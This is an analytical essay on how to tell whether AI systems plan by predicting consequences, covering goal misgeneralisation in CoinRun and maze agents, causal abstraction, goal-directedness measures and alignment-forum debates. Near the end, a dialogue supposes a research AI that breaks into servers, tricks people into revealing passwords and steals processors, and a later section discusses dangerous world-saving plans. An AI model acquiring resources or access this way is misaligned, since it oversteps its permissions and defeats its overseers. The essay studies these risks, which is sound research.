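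|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | 1 | 3 |

The seeker picks the smallest distance and the avoider picks the largest, so both output +1. Read as an avoider, the walker wants to get away from 4 but is wrong about which direction its steps take it. The two readings give the same output whenever x differs from y, which happens in 90 of the 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9. When x equals y, the seeker outputs 0, while the avoider is indifferent between −1 and +1.

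Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a planner p and a reward R, where the planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner that makes the pair fit π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. We therefore can't infer anything about the reward from the policy without assuming something about the planner.

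A natural response is to choose the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Three pairs are hardly longer than a description of π itself:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a perfect planner, with a reward only for following π
- a planner that always does as badly as possible, with a penalty only for following π

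No pair that fits can be much shorter than π either, because anyone who has the pair can compute π by applying p to R. So all three are within a fixed length of the shortest possible description. A realistic account of a person has to describe their biases and what they want separately, which takes information that π doesn't contain, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols.

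This theorem uses only the policy, so someone who can look inside the agent may be able to rule out more pairs. For example, the planner that ignores its reward describes the table version reasonably well but describes the scoring version's internals poorly.

### What interventions exclude

In the scoring version, changing a score can rule out the avoider reading. When the program considers +1, it computes position 3 and a distance of 1. Under that reading, position 3 is where −1 leads, so the distance is the score for −1. If an engineer raises that score from 1 to 6, an avoider should switch to −1, which now appears to lead farthest from y. But the program switches to 0, as in the earlier example.

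This restriction is principled because we expect any claim about causes to be right about what happens when something changes. But it doesn't rule out the earlier reading in which the walker always makes its worst choice, because that reading gives every number in the program the same role. The restriction also doesn't help with the sign version, which has no scores.

Agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions also doesn't by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

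### Why simple maps are not enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explicitly make implementation depend on which maps we allow. They compare an algorithm that checks whether two shapes match, then whether two faces match, and then whether the two answers are the same, with a circuit that checks the shapes but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, never comparing the faces separately. However, a map can recover the result of the missing face comparison from the shape check and the final answer. If we allow that map, the circuit implements the algorithm, and they ask whether we would want to say so.

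Allowing only individual neurons would be too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned this matching task, but in which no set of neurons corresponded directly to the algorithm's steps. A rotation, which is a kind of linear map, was enough to reveal them. A separate reason to prefer linear maps is that neurons add up weighted activations, so they can easily use information that a linear map can extract. But some small networks store information in other ways, and banning non-linear maps would miss it.

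Another reason for preferring linear maps is that they distinguish trained networks from random ones. Sutter and colleagues find this appealing but admit that they can't justify it formally. Without a further argument, preferring linear maps for this reason means choosing a restriction because it gives the answer we expected.

Linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't run. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but has no outgoing connections and so can't affect the output. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. If the two directions get equal weight, swapping the combined value from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence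 moves the activations by 1 along both, which may be enough to change "is" to "are" and make the model appear to choose verbs by gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false features in real models in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

The same mistake could make a network look consequentialist. A network might contain an accurate world model that has no effect on its outputs, and a linear map could combine the world model with whatever does control the outputs. A researcher who swapped the combined values would see the outputs change as if the network were acting on its predictions.

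A better restriction is that a reading must also work on inputs not used to construct it. Scientific theories are tested on new data for the same reason, and this restriction excludes the maps that failed on new names. But a false feature could still pass if the same accidental connection held for the new inputs, so the result depends on which inputs the researchers choose.

### Predictions that come true

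We could also require a system's supposed predictions to be mostly accurate. This counts against the avoider reading even if we don't look inside the program. Under the avoider reading, the walker at 2 expects to arrive at 1 when it outputs +1, but it arrives at 3. Over several steps, its supposed belief about its legs would be wrong every time.

The reason for this restriction is that an accurate world model is more useful to a system. But systems can have false world models, so a strict rule would exclude some real planners along with the bad readings. It is more reasonable to count false predictions as evidence against a reading, particularly if the system receives evidence that they are false and never corrects them. Even uncorrected predictions are weak evidence about the stepping program, because it cannot learn.

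The accuracy of the predictions also depends on what the program controls. If someone reverses the wires to the walker's motor, an output of +1 moves it left, so the correct prediction becomes x − k instead of x + k. From 2, the walker now moves to 1, then 0, away from its supposed target at 4. The avoider reading fits everywhere except at 4, where the walker stays put. The code and its inputs haven't changed, but requiring accurate predictions now favours the opposite goal.

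## How the answer depends on the inputs

Whether a system's predictions come true depends on what they are predictions of, and the numbers inside a program don't determine that. One approach is to decide what a number is about based on what it varies with now, and the main alternative is to decide based on what some past process selected it to track.

### What a variable varies with

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong proposes that, within a given set of environments, a variable inside an agent is a symbol for a variable outside it if and only if knowing the inner one lets us predict the outer one well. One way to measure this is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. He specifies the environments because people who deny that a machine understands something usually point to a situation in which it gets that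 thing wrong.

Searle, for example, denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong's explanation is that the thermostat's inner variable matches the temperature in a laboratory but not always elsewhere, such as when the sun shines on the thermometer. The variable matches the current in the wire from the thermometer much more reliably, so it is better to say that the thermostat measures current.

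By this test, x in the stepping program is a symbol for position when a position sensor supplies it and for temperature when a thermometer does. If somebody switches between the two sensors at random, x predicts neither quantity well, even though the code is the same in all three cases.

The test is less helpful for identifying predictions, which a consequentialist needs. When the program evaluates a step to the right, it computes x + 1. Anyone who knows x + 1 also knows x, so both have the same mutual information with the walker's present position. The test can show that both numbers relate to position, but not that x is the current position and x + 1 is the predicted position after a step.

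Someone also has to pick out the variables before applying the test. Armstrong left that problem for a later post, and one reader objected that starting from variables assumes much of what a theory of meaning has to explain.

Armstrong's other example is a network that has learned to tell black cats from white dogs. He argues that, for those pictures, it makes no sense to ask whether the network's output means "cat" or "black", because every cat in them is black and every dog is white. The question can be answered only when someone shows the network a white cat or a black dog. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) therefore treats what symbols refer to as a practical problem that algorithms have to solve at least partly empirically.

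### What training selected it for

Teleosemantics, the rival approach, explains what an inner state is about by its function. Defenders of teleosemantics usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Kingsbury calls the philosopher Ruth Millikan's version the most fully worked-out teleosemantic account of what beliefs are about.

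Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this distinction to a monkey's call, whose meaning depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave. Suppose they respond by climbing a tree, which helps them survive only when a leopard is nearby. Then the call means that a leopard is nearby, even if most calls are false alarms.

Training might count as a similar process, although it adjusts the weights of one network rather than choosing among many variants. Suppose we train one copy of the small network to steer a walker and another to run a thermostat, and both end up with the same weights. If we then feed temperatures to the copy trained to steer the walker, its x now stands for temperature by Armstrong's test. On a teleosemantic account, its x still stands for position but misrepresents it.

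The idea of a consumer also helps with forecasts. In the scoring version, the consumer of the three scores is the operation that picks the smallest. Picking the smallest is a good way to reach y only if each score is the distance that would remain after a step, so the scores are about what would happen next. In the receiver that decodes voltages, the same operation helps a user recover the original message, so the scores are about what the sender sent. Teleosemantics can therefore distinguish the walker from the receiver, which we could not do from the code alone.

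Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that teleosemantic theories explain how a representation can be wrong better than other naturalistic theories do, but imply that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. On these theories, two networks with the same weights, inputs and actuators could differ in whether they are consequentialist because they were trained differently. No experiment on the networks today could show which one was consequentialist, and they would behave identically from now on, so the difference would not help anyone predict what a network will do.

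### Inputs that hide the difference

On some inputs, a system that responds to a target can also behave exactly like one that doesn't. Suppose the stepping program controls the heating in a house so draughty that the room temperature, x, never reaches the dial setting, y. The program then always outputs +1, just like a program that ignores both inputs and always outputs +1. Of the 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, the two programs agree only on the 45 in which x is below y.

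We could say that the stepping program is still a consequentialist in this house, because being one is a disposition, like being fragile. A glass in a padded box is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the program would stop the heating if the room ever got warm enough. This fits how people normally talk, but someone has to decide which inputs count. If a system had to succeed on every possible input, nothing would qualify, since Armstrong expects even a superintelligent robot that is trying to measure temperature to fail in some environments. Some inputs also seem less relevant than others. A network that takes a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture receives 12,288 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. The network's behaviour on static is little evidence of its behaviour on recognisable pictures.

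Alternatively, we could define the property relative to a set of inputs, so that the program is a consequentialist in a house with some warm days but not in the draughty one. Then nobody has to consider inputs that never arise. But repairing the windows would change the program's status without changing the program. And researchers wanted the notion so that they could predict what a system will do with new inputs, and a verdict that covers only the inputs it has already received doesn't help with that.

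Looking inside the programs avoids part of this choice. Even in the draughty house, the scoring version computes three scores each time, while the constant program computes none. An engineer can still switch the output by raising the score for +1. But +1 always has the best score in that house, so her edit puts the program in a state it would never otherwise reach there. She is still testing a disposition, but by varying the program's inner states instead of its inputs.

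### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's view into a numerical measure, so we can calculate how much the inputs matter. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a system's outputs by supposing that it pursues a certain goal.

To calculate it, we choose a utility function U and imagine agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence. For each level of average utility that some policy could achieve, we take the agent that achieves it while acting as randomly as possible. If there is only one decision to make, this agent chooses option k with probability

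p(k) = e<sup>βU(k)</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>βU(j)</sup> over all options j)

where U(k) is the expected utility of option k in the present situation. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. For a system with n options, MEG is the average of

log p(actual output) − log(1/n)

over the inputs the system receives, using whichever β makes this average largest.

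MacDermott and colleagues imagine a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right equally often. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores about 0.28 bits. (They use natural logarithms, which make these scores 0.69 and 0.19.)

For the stepping program, let U be minus the distance from y after the step, and assume that the actuator works. Whenever x is below y, 0 leaves a distance one shorter than −1 does, and +1 leaves one shorter still, so

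p(+1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β</sup> + e<sup>−2β</sup>)

This is 0.67 for β = 1, 0.87 for β = 2, and approaches 1 as β grows. In the draughty house, both programs always output +1, so a perfect agent predicts them best. Each program scores log<sub>2</sub>(1) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/3) = log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.58 bits per decision, which is the maximum for three options.

The table compares this with the case where the programs receive all 100 pairs equally often. It also includes a different goal, getting as far to the right as possible.

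| Inputs | Goal | Stepping program (bits) | Constant program (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pairs with x below y | Reach y | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Only pairs with x below y | Go right | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| All 100 pairs | Reach y | 1.58 | 0.001 |
| All 100 pairs | Go right | 0 | 1.58 |

When x is always below y, both goals fit both programs perfectly, but when the inputs include all 100 pairs of x and y, only one goal fits each program. Even a few inputs with x above y help tell the programs apart. If x is above y one time in ten and below it otherwise, the constant program's score for reaching y falls to 0.81.

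A program that ignores its inputs can get the top score for any goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on which variables the goal may concern. If the goal may concern the system's own outputs, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, much as every policy maximises some utility function. A policy that always makes the worst choice also scores as high as one that always makes the best, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest a way to give it a negative score.

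MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence certain variables provide about a system's goals, and warn that a system can be goal-directed even when that evidence is lacking. On this interpretation, the tie in the draughty house is the right result, because nothing the two programs do there could distinguish them. But because the measure uses only behaviour, the sign and table versions get the same scores as the scoring version. The researchers think examining a network's internals might deal better with changes in its inputs, but they considered behavioural methods more practical for the time being.

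### The coin at the end of the level

Developers can create the same problem by accident when they choose training inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

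They ran similar experiments in other games:

| Game | Training inputs | Test inputs | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
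| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" were as hard to separate as "cat" and "black" in Armstrong's pictures. Teleosemantics doesn't clearly separate them either. The coin earned the reward, so we might say that training selected the network to track coins and that the network makes a mistake when it runs past one. But training strengthened going right just as much, which raises the same problem as Fodor's puzzle about the frog.

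Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic had learned different things. The critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall. A researcher who had inferred the network's goal from its critic would have predicted that the actor would stop there.

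The misgeneralisation became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost 20% of a level could cope with coins anywhere in it. So the original agent's behaviour was not due to a fixed inability to learn about coins.

None of this shows that the networks planned. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without inner search, and that their experiments don't address whether a network has learned to search. The actor that went through the wall might have learned only to press right and jump over things.

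### Inside a maze-solving network

A group of alignment researchers later examined one of the maze networks, which had about 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares of the maze. The researchers tested the network on mazes with cheese anywhere, and focused on those where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split, so that the mouse has to choose between them.

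The mouse reached the cheese in 69% of these mazes. The researchers used 8,000 mazes to look for factors that predicted its choice, and four of these factors correctly predicted the outcome in 83% of 2,000 new mazes. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to the top right corner, and when it was a shorter walk from where the routes divide. The straight-line distance to the cheese also mattered, even after they accounted for the length of the walk. A planner that only tried to reach the cheese quickly would have little reason to use that distance, because the mouse can't walk through walls. This suggests that the mouse was partly responding to how near the cheese looked.

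The researchers also recorded how a middle layer's activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted this difference while the network ran. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese where the routes divide fell from 81% to 3%. Adding the difference instead had hardly any effect, so they had not found a general desire for cheese that they could strengthen or weaken. Subtracting the difference worked in other mazes only if the cheese was in nearly the same place, which fits the idea that the subtraction kept information about the cheese from reaching the rest of the network.

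Eleven groups of activations in that layer appeared to track the cheese's location. The researchers could often send the mouse to a place with no cheese by raising a single activation in one group, especially if the place was towards the upper right. This comes close to passing the separate-variation test, but the sign version also passes that test without comparing options. So the experiment is good evidence that the network contains a changeable target, but it doesn't show that the network predicts where its moves lead.

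The network's target also depends on its inputs in a way that no single goal describes. The mouse mostly behaves as if it wants cheese when the cheese is nearby or towards the top right, but often behaves as if it wants the top-right corner when the cheese is far from that corner. The weights are the same in both cases, so we can't usefully say what the network is aiming at without specifying which mazes we mean.

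### Later work on unfamiliar inputs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how training can fail to distinguish between two goals. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. In the stepping program, every pair with x below y is non-distinguishing for the goals of going right and reaching y.

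A theorem shows that if the proportion of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average reward, some policy can pass training while pursuing the wrong goal on every level. For example, suppose the best possible average reward is 1, a policy passes if it averages above 0.98, and only 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that fails only those levels loses at most 0.01, so it passes. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, and CoinRun agents trained with 2% of coins in random places mostly did learn to look for the coin.

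Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the coin will then meet more and more levels in which ignoring it leads to a poor result. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible against a perfect adversary can't fall far short of the best result by pursuing the wrong goal. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. The method also requires developers to create levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and to reward the right behaviour in them. Another approach, in *CoinRun* (2023), lets the agent keep learning on the test levels without information about rewards there.

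Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent's training predicts its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them to find a different one. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had seen before. Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects. But Brown and Young used some of the pairs to calculate a single score for each object for each agent, and in about 90% of the other pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

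In Brown and Young's experiments, preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so what an agent had most recently learned to pursue was not enough to predict its choices. Shape usually affected those choices more than colour did, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines chose by colour. Brown and Young used one type of network and ran each agent's training only once, so other systems may favour different features.

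These results make the dispositional answer more attractive, because they suggest that networks often respond systematically to unfamiliar inputs and that a network's history is evidence of how it would respond. But stable preferences are not evidence of planning, because an agent that moved towards whatever looked most like its old target would also have them.

### Foresight on familiar ground

Reinforcement learning can be model-based or model-free. A model-based system learns to predict what its actions lead to and plans with those predictions, while a model-free system only learns which actions have tended to bring reward. In a forum exchange, one participant suggested that "consequentialist agent" was mostly the alignment community's name for a model-based agent. Another disagreed, because a model-free system on familiar inputs does many things that look foresighted, and does them because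 of what they eventually led to in the past. Many model-free systems store an estimate of the total reward to come for each action in each situation, and the second participant suggested that this estimate was an anticipated consequence.

Suppose a walker has to fetch a key on its left before it can open a door on its right. After enough practice, a model-free walker gives a high value to stepping left when it has no key. Someone watching would say it accepts a short-term loss for a later gain. But if the key appears on the right for the first time, the walker may still go left, because its stored values come from games in which the key was on the left.

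The first participant accepted that stored values amount to a kind of implicit planning, but replied that they can't explore new possibilities as explicit planning can. He thought the early systems that learned to play Atari games relied on clever rules of thumb that worked in most situations. He also accepted that a model-free method could produce a network that plans if the training was varied enough. So neither the name of the training method nor foresighted behaviour on familiar inputs is enough to show how a network works. The other participant preferred to think of consequentialism as a matter of degree, with the most consequentialist systems estimating consequences well even in unfamiliar situations.

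### Planning in some contexts only

A system may also use different methods for different inputs. We could write a version of the stepping program that looks up its output for the 100 pairs in its table and scores the three options for any other pair. A researcher who tested it only on whole numbers from 0 to 9 would find no search, even with full access to its inner states, because none takes place. She would find a search if she tested x = 12 and y = 15. Whether this program searches internally has a definite answer for each input, but no single answer covers all inputs.

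In his dialogue with Gillen, MacDermott argues that advanced AI systems could be like this. He imagines an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning project. It needs to set objectives, break them down, and revise its plans, so it must be goal-directed in some sense. Yet it might know how to break into a server and take control of more processors but never use that knowledge in its plans. If it learned research by imitating people who never stole processors, it might combine their habits in new ways without ever considering theft.

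The AI MacDermott imagines would not come up with the plan to steal processors, whereas an AI with a rule against stealing them would consider the plan and reject it. He suggests that developers could build such an AI by further training a model with broad knowledge on research. The model would learn many effective strategies, including a few that its developers disliked and failed to catch, but it would not start searching through everything it knew for ways to succeed.

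Gillen replies that this kind of division becomes less likely as systems become more capable. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some piece of knowledge, find a way to get it, and use it to continue. An AI that makes new discoveries must have learned to do this in thousands of different contexts. He finds it strange to suppose that such an AI would fail to do the same when it lacked processors.

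Gillen mainly argues by comparing how unfamiliar the two tasks are. To get more processors, the AI must realise that the project needs them, find some on a server, and try one way after another to get access, such as asking people, looking for passwords, tricking someone into revealing one, or exploiting a program it is allowed to run. He claims that in any really novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than these steps do. If the AI can manage those parts, unfamiliarity won't stop it from taking these steps.

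Gillen admits that "different" is not well defined, and that the right measure would depend on what the training algorithm finds easy to generalise. MacDermott had no refutation and said he needed to think about it. He preferred to discuss whether the AI would tend to take the route rather than whether it could, and Gillen agreed that he had meant the question of tendency. The comparison gives stronger support for the claim that the AI could take the route than for the claim that it would, because training might have penalised tricking people into revealing passwords without penalising anything in the novel parts of research. Gillen's expectation applies to problems that developers have not specifically trained against.

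MacDermott later gave a reason to doubt that a system can use everything it knows when it plans. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Such a model could more easily plan a trick on Cruise that relied on this fact than a similar trick on his mother. Gillen accepts that some knowledge is harder to retrieve. But he thinks the habit of looking for useful knowledge is more general than any particular fact, so a capable researcher would apply it to any subject.

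They also discussed a simpler case, in which developers train a model to answer "blah" whenever a prompt contains that word and to pursue goals competently otherwise. MacDermott was more than 80% confident that the model would usually learn a separate rule for such prompts instead of searching for ways to say "blah". Gillen pointed out that it might instead plan as usual, with an added preference for saying the word, and that training on behaviour alone doesn't determine which. He came to agree with MacDermott about a single word, but not about longer behaviour. MacDermott proposed an experiment on existing networks, in which researchers would teach a network a complicated algorithm, train it on the "blah" task as well, and then examine its internals to see whether it had modified the algorithm or bypassed it.

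## How the answer depends on what the outputs control

Two systems can run the same computation on the same inputs and differ only in what their outputs do. A forum commenter first compared Google Maps with a thermostat. Google Maps searches for the best route between two places and can plan around obstacles on its map. A thermostat does much less, yet it is the one people are tempted to describe as trying to achieve something. The commenter then imagined a website where users type in their thermostat's readings and see what the heater should do. The website performs the same computation as the thermostat, but it doesn't seem to be an agent.

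The commenter explains that a thermostat gets its input from the room and its output acts on the room. With both connections, even a very simple computation can produce behaviour that suits Dennett's intentional stance. If this is right, more search doesn't make up for a missing connection, since Google Maps searches far more than a thermostat does.

But outputs shown on a screen can still have reliable effects. Suppose a hotel employee checks the website every minute and sets the heater as it recommends. The room then warms up much as it would if a wire connected the website to the heater. Nothing in the website's code shows whether anyone is following its advice. The answer depends on how reliably something, whether a person or a wire, turns the outputs into effects.

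### Where the system ends

A participant in another forum discussion made a related point about a calculator. We can describe a calculator as an agent that aims at correct sums, but it isn't useful to describe it as having preferences about anything outside its calculations. It could still be part of a larger system that does have such preferences, such as a program that trades shares to make as much money as possible. Considered on its own, the calculator is still a tool, even though the whole program isn't.

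These two verdicts are compatible because they are about different systems. The trading program selects purchases by their predicted results, and the calculator only supplies some of the numbers. So the boundary problem doesn't make the answer arbitrary, as long as we say which system we mean. But it leads to error when someone shows that one component is a tool and concludes that the system containing it is safe.

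The same participant thought that a language model trained only to predict varied text is close to the calculator. Developers can build a system around it that has preferences about the world, sometimes with just a prompt. Another participant expected most of the agency of AI systems to come from software that repeatedly prompts a model to plan, criticise its plan and carry it out. He was 85% confident that if AI systems could write novels as good as those in a typical bookshop, they could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

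Someone objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement. The participant who had made the prediction replied that they could survey AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. Such a survey could settle a bet and might show how useful researchers find the intentional stance, but it wouldn't show whether the model compares predicted outcomes internally.

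### Reversing the wires

An actuator may also not do what a system's computation assumes. If the wires to the walker's motor are reversed, as in the earlier example, an output of k moves it by −k. If the scoring version starts at 2 with its target at 4, it moves left forever, because at every position it computes that +1 will bring it closer.

A *learning version* could recover. It stores one extra number, s, which starts at +1, and it predicts x + s × k instead of x + k. After every step except 0, it divides the distance it actually moved by k and stores the result as the new s. Its first output is also +1, which moves it by −1, so s becomes −1. At position 1 it then computes:

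- k = −1: |1 + 1 − 4| = 2
- k = 0: |1 + 0 − 4| = 3
- k = +1: |1 − 1 − 4| = 4

The smallest value is 2, so it outputs −1 and moves right.

| Steps taken | Position of scoring version | Position of learning version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 |

We would naturally say that the scoring version still wants to reach 4 but has a false model of its legs. Its computation hasn't changed since before the rewiring, when it did reach its target, and replacing x + k with x − k would make it work again. The avoider reading makes its predictions accurate, but doesn't explain why the walker stays put at 4. If the walker had been built with its wires reversed, so that it had never reached a target, staying put at the target would be its only behaviour that favoured the false-model reading.

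The sign version, which only checks whether x or y is larger, would follow exactly the same path to the left. It contains no prediction, so it can't contain a false one. It seems to fail only because its rule suited the old wiring. A system that fails when its actuators change may therefore have a false world model or none.

The scoring version's code alone doesn't show whether its predictions concern the effects of its outputs, because the receiver that decodes voltages can run the same code. The learning version also helps with this problem, because it uses the next value of x to correct its predictions. Suppose an engineer installs it as a receiver on a wire that normally carries 2 volts. The first time it outputs +1 or −1, the normal voltage stays at 2, so it sets s to 0. After that, x + s × k is 2 for every k, all three options get the same score, and the receiver stops decoding.

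So a program that learns from the results of its outputs can be interpreted in fewer ways than one that doesn't. The code still doesn't show whether x is a position or a temperature, but this no longer matters much, because either way the program selects outputs by what they do to x. One could also still say that the walker wants to get away from y and always makes its worst choice. Even so, the learning version is a much better candidate for an internal consequentialist than the original program.

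### Acting differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

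The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but because of ice it moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left.

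Kenton and colleagues also want to identify what the mouse is aiming at. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. They prove that such experiments correctly identify decisions and objectives under certain assumptions. For example, agents must always make the best choice for their objectives, and the experimenter must be able to change how the world works in a way that the agents can learn about.

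Under this definition, a frozen system may not be an agent even when the process that produced it is. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat attached to it will not adapt, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the trained network generally isn't, because its policy no longer changes. They admit that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

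This is a good definition, but of a property other than being internally consequentialist. The scoring version fails the test even though it compares three predicted results every time it runs. A frozen network could compare thousands of plans using an accurate world model and still fail if someone changed its actuators and its inputs didn't reveal the change.

A system can also pass without predicting anything. For example, a table version could reverse the sign of every entry whenever a step takes it farther from y. With the wires reversed, it would go from 2 to 1, reverse its entries, and then move to 4 exactly as the learning version does.

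The two versions behave differently under another change to the world. Suppose the wires are normal but each step covers three places, and the walker is at 3 with its target at 4. The learning version steps to 6, sets s to 3, returns to 3 and stays there, because it can't get any closer. The table version moves between 3, 6 and 9 forever. Adapting to many different changes is therefore much better evidence of a world model than adapting to one, which is only weak evidence.

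*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) supports this with an example of a doctor who adapts treatments as the diseases in a population change. An observer who can't see the diseases, but can intervene on them and watch the treatment policy adapt, can work out how common they are and how one affects another. In simulations, this method identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the agents adapted fairly poorly.

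Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the real objective, whatever leads directly to it will look like the objective instead. The level of detail also matters, as in actor-critic training. In their model, the actor only tries to follow the critic's advice, and the critic only tries to predict the reward accurately. Together they systematically influence the reward, and a coarser model correctly represents them as one agent that seeks it. A modeller who treats the critic as the only agent could miss this and conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

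Their definition can also apply to systems that only display things. An earlier proposal was to reward a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than actual clicks, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such user models from records of past behaviour. If people started to respond differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the model's predictions and then what the recommender shows. By their definition, such a recommender could be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

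### Plans that nobody carries out

Some alignment researchers think it makes little difference whether a powerful planning system has actuators. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, both alignment researchers, discussed this in 2021. Ngo distinguished between a system that writes plans for any situation described to it and an agent that tries to achieve something in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the first kind of system was a coherent idea and might be somewhat less dangerous. But he said it would become the dangerous kind if someone gave it a description of the actual world, without any other change to its internals.

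Yudkowsky attributed consequentialism to the work rather than to the system that does it. He suggested imagining a paperclip-maximising AI as a mindless, faulty time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine is dangerous because some outputs that lead to more paperclips also kill people. Similarly, he saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligent AI sending its designs for molecular machines straight to a laboratory and people retyping those designs into an email.

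Ngo wondered whether a planner that gave only short, general plans would have fewer ways to cause harm. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. A program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is completely safe, but its very general plan is useless. Finding a plan that people can't think of themselves requires a system that understands a great deal about the world and can work out the consequences of many possible actions.

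Rohin Shah agreed that plans with a large impact need this kind of reasoning, but was more optimistic. He argued that a plan people have to carry out can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that they don't realise where it leads. He thought this might keep such systems safe until they were capable enough to help prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that plans powerful enough to save the world would not be significantly safer if humans carried them out.

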